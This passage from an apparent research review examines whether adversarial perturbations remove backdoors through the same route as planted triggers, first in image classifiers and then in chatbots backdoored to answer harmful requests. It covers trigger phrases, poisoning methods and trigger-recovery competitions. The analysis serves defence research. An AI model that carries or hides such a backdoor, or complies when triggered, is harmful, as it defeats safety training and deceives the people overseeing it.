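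The practical method alternates between attack and repair. Wei and colleagues search for a perturbation that raises the loss of both networks and keeps their output probabilities similar. They then train the network on clean images with an added penalty,

−log(1 − p_ỹ(x̃))

where x̃ is the adversarial example, ỹ is the wrong label that the backdoored network gives it, and p_ỹ is the probability that the network under repair gives to the same label. The penalty discourages agreement with the backdoored network but does not ask for the correct label.

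Wei and colleagues also ran an ablation that comes closer to the missing control. On Tiny ImageNet, they separately varied the method for making adversarial examples and the training loss. The table gives the ASR with clean accuracy in brackets. LF is a backdoor with a smooth, low-frequency trigger.

| Adversarial examples | Training loss | BadNets | Blend | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Penalty on agreement | 0.27% (50.60%) | 0.02% (51.47%) | 0.72% (51.31%) |
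| Shared | Ordinary | 0.30% (37.21%) | 1.77% (38.35%) | 0.17% (36.68%) |
| Ordinary | Penalty on agreement | 28.57% (53.05%) | 69.22% (53.16%) | 68.65% (52.57%) |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.48% (46.66%) | 38.03% (46.39%) | 13.68% (46.69%) |

Shared examples removed the backdoor much better than ordinary ones under either loss. This suggests that not all high-loss images would work equally well, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the type of example. Under the ordinary loss, shared examples also lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points more than ordinary ones, so they probably changed the network more. Under the agreement penalty, the clean accuracies are close, but the penalty is zero whenever the original backdoored network classifies the example correctly. As the repair progresses, ordinary attacks on the changing network may fool the original less often, which would leave little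 to train on.

One could separate these explanations by searching for shared examples with a benign network as the reference instead of the backdoored one. If those examples removed the backdoor just as well, they would be effective for a reason unrelated to the trigger. It would also help to know what fraction of adversarial examples have the target label, but the ablation does not include this.

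The assumption about the attacker's budget matters less than the bound suggests. The budget in these experiments let each pixel value change by at most 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The method failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, where the trigger's average size was 0.348, and worked against it on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method may fail when the trigger lies outside the budget. But a white BadNets patch changes any pixel darker than 0.8 by more than 0.2, so it lies outside the budget on almost every photograph, and the method still lowered the ASR for BadNets to 1.53% on CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet.

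The bound therefore cannot explain the success on BadNets. The hypothesis can explain it if faint perturbations activate the same neurons as the bright patch and training on the perturbed images weakens those neurons. A general disturbance of the weights could also explain it, but the disturbance would have to be larger than the one caused by training on clean images, because plain fine-tuning had almost no effect on BadNets in the Tiny-ImageNet tests by Mu and colleagues.

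Another defence, I-BAU, trains on universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to all images. If perturbations must act like the trigger to remove it, I-BAU should work well against fixed triggers and badly against image-specific ones. Wei and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where I-BAU left an ASR of 1.21% for BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger, and 63.36% for the input-aware attack, which uses image-specific ones. But I-BAU left 98.31% for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, and Niu and colleagues measured only 2.04% for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. These results are too inconsistent to support the prediction.

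### Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data

In ordinary adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the adversarial examples correctly. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that this helped a backdoor form, although it might be expected to prevent one if adversarial examples act like triggered images. They stamped a small patch on 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels unchanged. They then trained two networks of the same design on the poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially.

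| Dataset | Patch size | ASR, normal training | ASR, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, normal → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% → 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90% → 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 21 × 21 | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% → 55.5% |

The perturbations were too small to hide the patch. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they could change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. If a patch turns a black pixel white, perturbations can darken the white pixel to 247 and brighten the black one to 8, which still leaves them 239 levels apart. Even a one-pixel patch is therefore a much larger change than the perturbations could make to that pixel. On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel patch had an attack success rate of 31.1% after normal training and 69.8% after adversarial training.

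Weng and colleagues attribute the increase to the features that adversarial training favours. The attacks make many subtle image features unreliable, so the network depends more on features that small perturbations cannot alter. A conspicuous patch that always comes with the target label is an excellent feature of this kind. Heatmaps of which pixels most affect the output support this explanation, showing that the adversarially trained network relies more on features that people can recognise.

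The ASR also rose for triggers other than patches. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 33.5% to 72.4% for a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, and from 84.2% to 90.9% for a watermark. But the ASR can also change for reasons unrelated to robustness. Adding denoising layers without adversarial training raised it from 64.1% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10, yet the network still classified none of the adversarial examples correctly. Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that whether adversarial training helps depends on the trigger.

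These results are consistent with the success of adversarial fine-tuning. In the experiments of Weng and colleagues, the training data still contained the poisoned images, which rewarded the network for using the patch. Adversarial fine-tuning with clean data removes that reward.

The results count against the equivalence claim for conspicuous patches. During adversarial training, the network trains on many correctly labeled, perturbed images from other classes. If those perturbations acted like the patch, the network would learn that the patch does not indicate the target class. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor instead became almost perfectly reliable. The perturbations may still have resembled the trigger if the poisoned images outweighed them, or if the network fit both sets of images by learning to distinguish a faint imitation from the real patch.

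The earlier two-input classifier, with its trigger neuron max(0, x₂ − b), shows how adversarial training could make a backdoor harder for attacks to find without making it less effective. A clean image has x₂ = 0, and the full trigger sets x₂ to 1. Suppose an attack can raise x₂ by at most 0.03. Adversarial training then penalises any threshold b below 0.03, because attacks could activate the neuron and change the label. Raising b to 0.1 removes this weakness and leaves the trigger working. If adversarial training has this effect on backdoored networks, untargeted attacks within the limit used in training should show little preference for the target label. Weng and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded but not which labels they produced.

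Neural Cleanse did find these backdoors. It limits how many pixels a pattern covers, not how much those pixels change. After finding a pattern, the defender trains the network to ignore it. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this lowered the attack success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained one. The comparison is imperfect because the normally trained network also had a backdoor with changed labels. Still, it suggests that the changes an optimiser may make strongly affect whether optimisation leads to the trigger.

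### When a repaired network still has its backdoor

All these defences count as successful when the original trigger stops working. But a low ASR means only that triggered images no longer receive the target label, and they may still receive another wrong one. After the repair by Wei and colleagues, the Blend trigger on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 6.14%, yet the network classified only 64.89% of triggered images correctly, compared with 90.96% of clean images. This is unsurprising, because their penalty does not require the correct label. Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the trigger itself, since laying a second picture over a photograph can make a benign network misclassify it too.

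Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) argue in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that many apparently repaired networks still contain the backdoor in a dormant form. They tested six repair methods, including Shared Adversarial Unlearning. A slightly altered version of the original trigger could usually make the repaired networks produce the target label again.

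Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor remained inside the network. They picked the neurons whose activity the trigger changed most in the backdoored network, then compared these neurons' activity on triggered images before and after the repair. The score is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for a clean one. It stayed high for several repaired networks whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. It was lower for networks repaired with Shared Adversarial Unlearning, I-BAU and FT-SAM, which they attribute to these methods' resemblance to adversarial training. That fits the idea that training on perturbations changes the neurons the trigger uses.

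The score probably overstates how much of the backdoor survives. A repaired network, unlike a separately trained clean one, starts from the backdoored network's weights, so its neurons keep much of their old behaviour even if the backdoor is gone. Scoring randomly chosen neurons in the same layers would show how much of the similarity comes from these shared starting weights alone.

A neuron can also keep responding to the trigger after losing its influence on the label. As the last-layer calculation shows, training can reduce the weight from a backdoor neuron to the target label and leave the neuron's response intact. One repair method, FST, reinitialises the last layer, and the networks it repaired had a notably high score. In such a case, the localisation claim could still be true of the repaired network, because the same neurons would respond to the trigger even though it no longer affects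 the label.

Optimised perturbations also fool ordinary networks, so the reactivation results must be compared with a benign baseline, which Zhu and colleagues provide. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, their strongest method produced the target label in 93.92% of cases on repaired networks and 85.00% on clean ones. For networks repaired with Shared Adversarial Unlearning, the average was 91.48%. The gap was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, with 71.04% on repaired networks and 39.76% on clean ones. The repaired networks were therefore more vulnerable than clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 most of the reactivation rate would have occurred without a backdoor.

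This baseline gives more reason to doubt Abad and colleagues' claim that the backdoor survived in their repaired networks. Zhu and colleagues reached 85% on clean networks with a limit of about 13 brightness levels, less than half the limit Abad and colleagues used. However, the two attacks differ in other ways, including whether the image already carries the trigger.

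## Evidence from language models

In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, and the target is a behaviour rather than a label. For example, a chatbot that normally refuses harmful requests might comply whenever the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The equivalent of an adversarial perturbation is either a string found by an optimiser or a direct change to the model's internal activations.

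The localisation claim applies to language models unchanged. The selection claim becomes that searching for strings that produce the backdoor behaviour ends up activating the backdoor neurons. The equivalence claim is that those strings produce it through the same internal mechanism as the planted phrase. Most searches fix the behaviour in advance, so, like targeted attacks on images, they can't show that a backdoor diverts attacks with other aims. Optimised strings can also make chatbots without a backdoor comply with harmful requests, so a successful string is weak evidence about the backdoor unless the same search does worse on a model without one.

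### Backdoor critical neurons

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted four backdoors in each of five open chatbots, some by poisoning the training data and some by editing the weights. All four made the chatbot answer harmful questions. The researchers then searched for short strings that had the same effect on each model, without using the planted trigger.

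To find the responsible neurons, they compared average activations in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A_trig is a neuron's average activation on harmful questions with the found strings. A_normal is the midpoint between its average on harmful questions without them and its average on benign questions. The comparison resembles trigger-activated change (TAC) in image models. A neuron counts as a "backdoor critical neuron" if both values are positive and

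A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

with η between 1 and 1.5 and λ at 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model. In some parts of the block, a neuron also counts if the two values have opposite signs and differ by more than η. Li and colleagues then multiplied the weights of these neurons by a small factor, which weakens them without removing them. This affected between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four backdoors.

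| Model | Planted trigger, before | Found strings, before | Planted trigger, after | Found strings, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 80.34% | 10.45% | 9.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 81.68% | 0.18% | 0.26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.00% | 32.21% | 0.27% | 4.43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 66.03% | 1.46% | 0.39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 67.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

Across the five models, the planted triggers' average success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary conversation and coding tests. For the found strings on Qwen3-8B, the paper's appendix gives 2.08% instead of 0.01%, but the difference hardly changes the overall result.

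Weakening a thousandth of the neurons was thus enough to disable most of these backdoors, which is good evidence for a weak form of the localisation claim. It is less clear that these neurons are specific to the backdoor. Li and colleagues define a critical neuron as one that behaves differently on triggered questions than on either benign questions or harmful ones without the trigger, but their formula compares its activation on triggered questions only with A_normal, the midpoint of its activations on the other two kinds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on benign questions, which the model answers, 0 on harmful ones, which it refuses, and 4 on harmful ones with the trigger, which it answers. A_normal is then 2, and the neuron passes both tests, although it may simply be active whenever the model is going to answer. This is the same as the class-membership explanation, except that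 the class is "answers the question" instead of "aeroplane".

Such neurons probably exist, because Li and colleagues also found that harmful questions with the trigger come to resemble benign ones in the deeper layers. When they reduced the weights of the critical neurons almost to zero, ordinary performance collapsed, so at least some of them matter for ordinary answers. The paper omits the two most useful controls, which are weakening the same number of random neurons and applying the whole procedure to a model without a backdoor.

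### Attention heads and directions

Other studies locate backdoors in larger parts of the network. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified the feed-forward blocks as the most important part of the backdoor. More recent work often points to attention heads, which pass information between tokens. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling a single head's learned attention pattern in certain layers lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues that measures how much each head contributes to a backdoor, then combines the important heads into one vector. Adding this vector strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it suppresses the backdoor.

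Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch languages. They compared the ten heads most important for the trigger with the ten that normally encode the output language. Three to six heads were in both sets (an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). In a model with several hundred heads, two random sets of ten would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor takes over existing language components instead of building its own.

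The trigger and ordinary French can still differ inside the network even though they share heads. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, which a nine-token Latin phrase switches from English to French. Linear classifiers trained to identify a text's language classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers. The same heads can carry both signals if they write them in different directions, so a direction may separate the backdoor from ordinary behaviour when a list of heads can't.

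*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching triggers using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions called features. Some features in the attention and feed-forward blocks detected the triggers almost perfectly, yet silencing them rarely stopped the switch. Silencing features in the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer takes as input and adds to, could stop it, and activating some of them caused the switch without the trigger. Choosing neurons by how they respond to the trigger may therefore miss those that control the behaviour, and an adversarial string that activates a trigger-detecting feature does not necessarily work through the part of the network that controls it.

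### Producing the behaviour without finding the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested directly whether searches find planted triggers (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). The organisers trained a model on 1,000 trigger–target pairs, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Participants received all 100 targets but the triggers for only 20, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

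The winning team's strings scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target text but only 0.167 for resembling the planted triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some word sequences by chance. If an exactly recovered trigger scores 1 and every other trigger scores 0.14, the winning score is equivalent to recovering about 3% of the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the challenge and hypothesizes that the gap between producing the target text and recovering the trigger grows with model size.

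Maloyan and colleagues also report that the planted triggers were often not local optima. Small changes to a trigger could produce a string that scored better on the search objective, so an optimiser starting at the trigger would move away from it. This is evidence against the idea that the trigger is the best shortcut available and that optimisation tends to end there.

One team's observation is more favourable to the hypothesis. A search for one target was much faster when it started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target. Training on the 1,000 pairs may have given all the triggers a common internal effect that helps the optimiser. Confirming this would require starting other searches from similar sentences that had never been triggers.

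*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that used five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot. Each copy had a different backdoor trigger that worked on any prompt and made the chatbot comply with harmful requests. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. On the first chatbot, the average score was 2.7 without a trigger and −12.0 with the planted one. Strings from seven of the twelve teams scored between −4.5 and −7.0, so they produced much of the harmful behaviour but were weaker than the trigger.

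One team recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. It found them by comparing the five models' token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, to see which ones training had changed most. The organisers had also hinted that some triggers were readable English. The recoveries therefore show that planting a trigger leaves traces in the weights, but not that a search for harmful behaviour would find the trigger.

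On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the best submitted string beat the trigger, scoring −7.1 against the trigger's −5.2, and shared no tokens with it. Rando and colleagues call this the only string that beat a planted trigger, but their results include another on the same model, which scored −6.0.

### When searches do recover the trigger

More recent methods sometimes recover short triggers. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked among the top five single-token candidates for all five poisoned models, but never first.

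*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports much better recovery of the same phrase, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies the method to backdoors that make answers longer. Across four models and two datasets, the method recovered 24 to 30 out of a possible 30, compared with 7 to 19 for an alternative method. These totals probably count tokens over ten runs. Both methods recovered a one-token trigger every time.

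The method's full name, class subspace orthogonalization, suggests that it steers the search away from ordinary features of the target class. If so, its success would fit the idea that either those features or the backdoor can trigger the target behaviour in a backdoored model. A search that accepts either may find a string unrelated to the backdoor, while one that avoids the ordinary features is more likely to find the planted phrase.

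Extra information can also make recovery possible. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used the model's output logits, the scores it assigns to possible next tokens, to recover some triggers exactly. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues extracted this data in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, their scanner produced no false positives on 13 benign models and found working triggers for most models trained to write vulnerable code.

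Memorisation helps less when the trigger is a theme instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. In any case, recovering a trigger from memory is not evidence that adversarial attacks would find it.

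In a 2025 post, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to internal activations instead of strings. They learned vectors that made a model carry out the backdoored action without the trigger, then interpreted these vectors to infer the trigger. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. So even with full access to the activations, a perturbation that has the right effect may not resemble the trigger.

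Clean models have served as a comparison for detecting backdoors, but not for individual strings. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), two teams using methods classed as trigger inversion separated backdoored from clean language models perfectly in one test round. If the teams relied on what their trigger searches found, planting a backdoor must have changed what optimisation finds. That would support a loose version of the selection claim, but it would not identify the neurons involved.

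### The same route or a different one

A string that produces the malicious behaviour without resembling the trigger may activate the same internal mechanism as the planted phrase, just as a faint pattern might activate a neuron trained on a bright patch. Or it may weaken the model's refusals in a way that would work on any chatbot. Because the answers could be identical in both cases, *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) treats recovering the malicious behaviour and recovering the exact trigger as separate tasks. The attacker can also affect the result by using a training method that makes the backdoor ignore near variants of its trigger.

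The success rates that Li and colleagues measured give some support to a shared route. In Qwen2.5-7B, three planted triggers worked on 73% to 88% of harmful questions, and the strings found in those models worked on 75% to 81%. The fourth trigger worked on only 28%, and the strings found in that model on 30%. If the strings exploited a general weakness of Qwen2.5-7B, their success should not have depended so much on the backdoor. But the researchers kept only strings that reached at least 90% of the planted trigger's success rate, which may have created part of the match. The four methods of planting a backdoor may also have weakened refusals to different degrees.

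Weakening the critical neurons mostly stopped both the found strings and the planted triggers from working, which also fits a shared route. This would be especially informative if the researchers chose the neurons using only the found strings, but the paper does not make clear whether they did so when testing the planted triggers. The neurons could also be ones that control compliance in general, in which case weakening them would block the strings and the triggers even if the two used separate routes.

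*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison almost by accident. The researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B with a long random string as its trigger. Before they trained the model on the word "BadMagic", adding the word to harmful requests made it comply with 33% of them, compared with 5% without the word. Two other copies, whose triggers were a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure, complied with only 9% and 5% of harmful requests when "BadMagic" was added.

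An odd word therefore mattered mainly where the planted trigger was also an odd string, which suggests that the word partly activated the backdoor. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-7B but not clear in Mistral-7B, and each rate comes from only 99 requests. The result shows that different inputs can share a route, but it does not show that optimisation selects that route, because "BadMagic" did not come from an adversarial search.

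Iwahana and colleagues also made the closest internal measurement so far. They compared the directions of the average TAC vectors for pairs of planted triggers. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a random string and a writing style. They warn that similar outputs may explain part of the similarity, since all the triggers led the model to answer harmful requests.

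Their defence gives some causal evidence for a shared mechanism. They planted a second "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the success rates of three unknown triggers from 78–93% to 1–7%, while training on refusals without the dummy backdoor left them at 24–88%. But a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The backdoors may therefore share the mechanism that produces the behaviour more than the one that detects the trigger.

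Successful repair is also weak evidence that two triggers are equivalent. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that in image models with a known target class, unlearning can reduce the attack success rate to below 30% even when randomly generated images are used instead of the trigger.

To tell the two routes apart, an experimenter could give a backdoored model the same harmful requests with the planted trigger, with strings optimised on that model, and with strings optimised on a benign copy. The strings from the benign copy should be limited to those that also make the backdoored model comply. If optimisation uses the backdoor, the trigger's effect on the middle-layer activations should be closer to that of the strings from the backdoored model than to that of the strings from the benign copy. The model complies in every case, so compliance alone could not explain the difference.

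The experimenter could then silence neurons or a direction chosen using only the planted trigger. If the strings from the backdoored model stopped working but those from the benign copy still worked, that would strongly support the equivalence claim. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Iwahana and colleagues measured activation changes only for planted triggers, and Li and colleagues weakened neurons without testing strings from a benign model.
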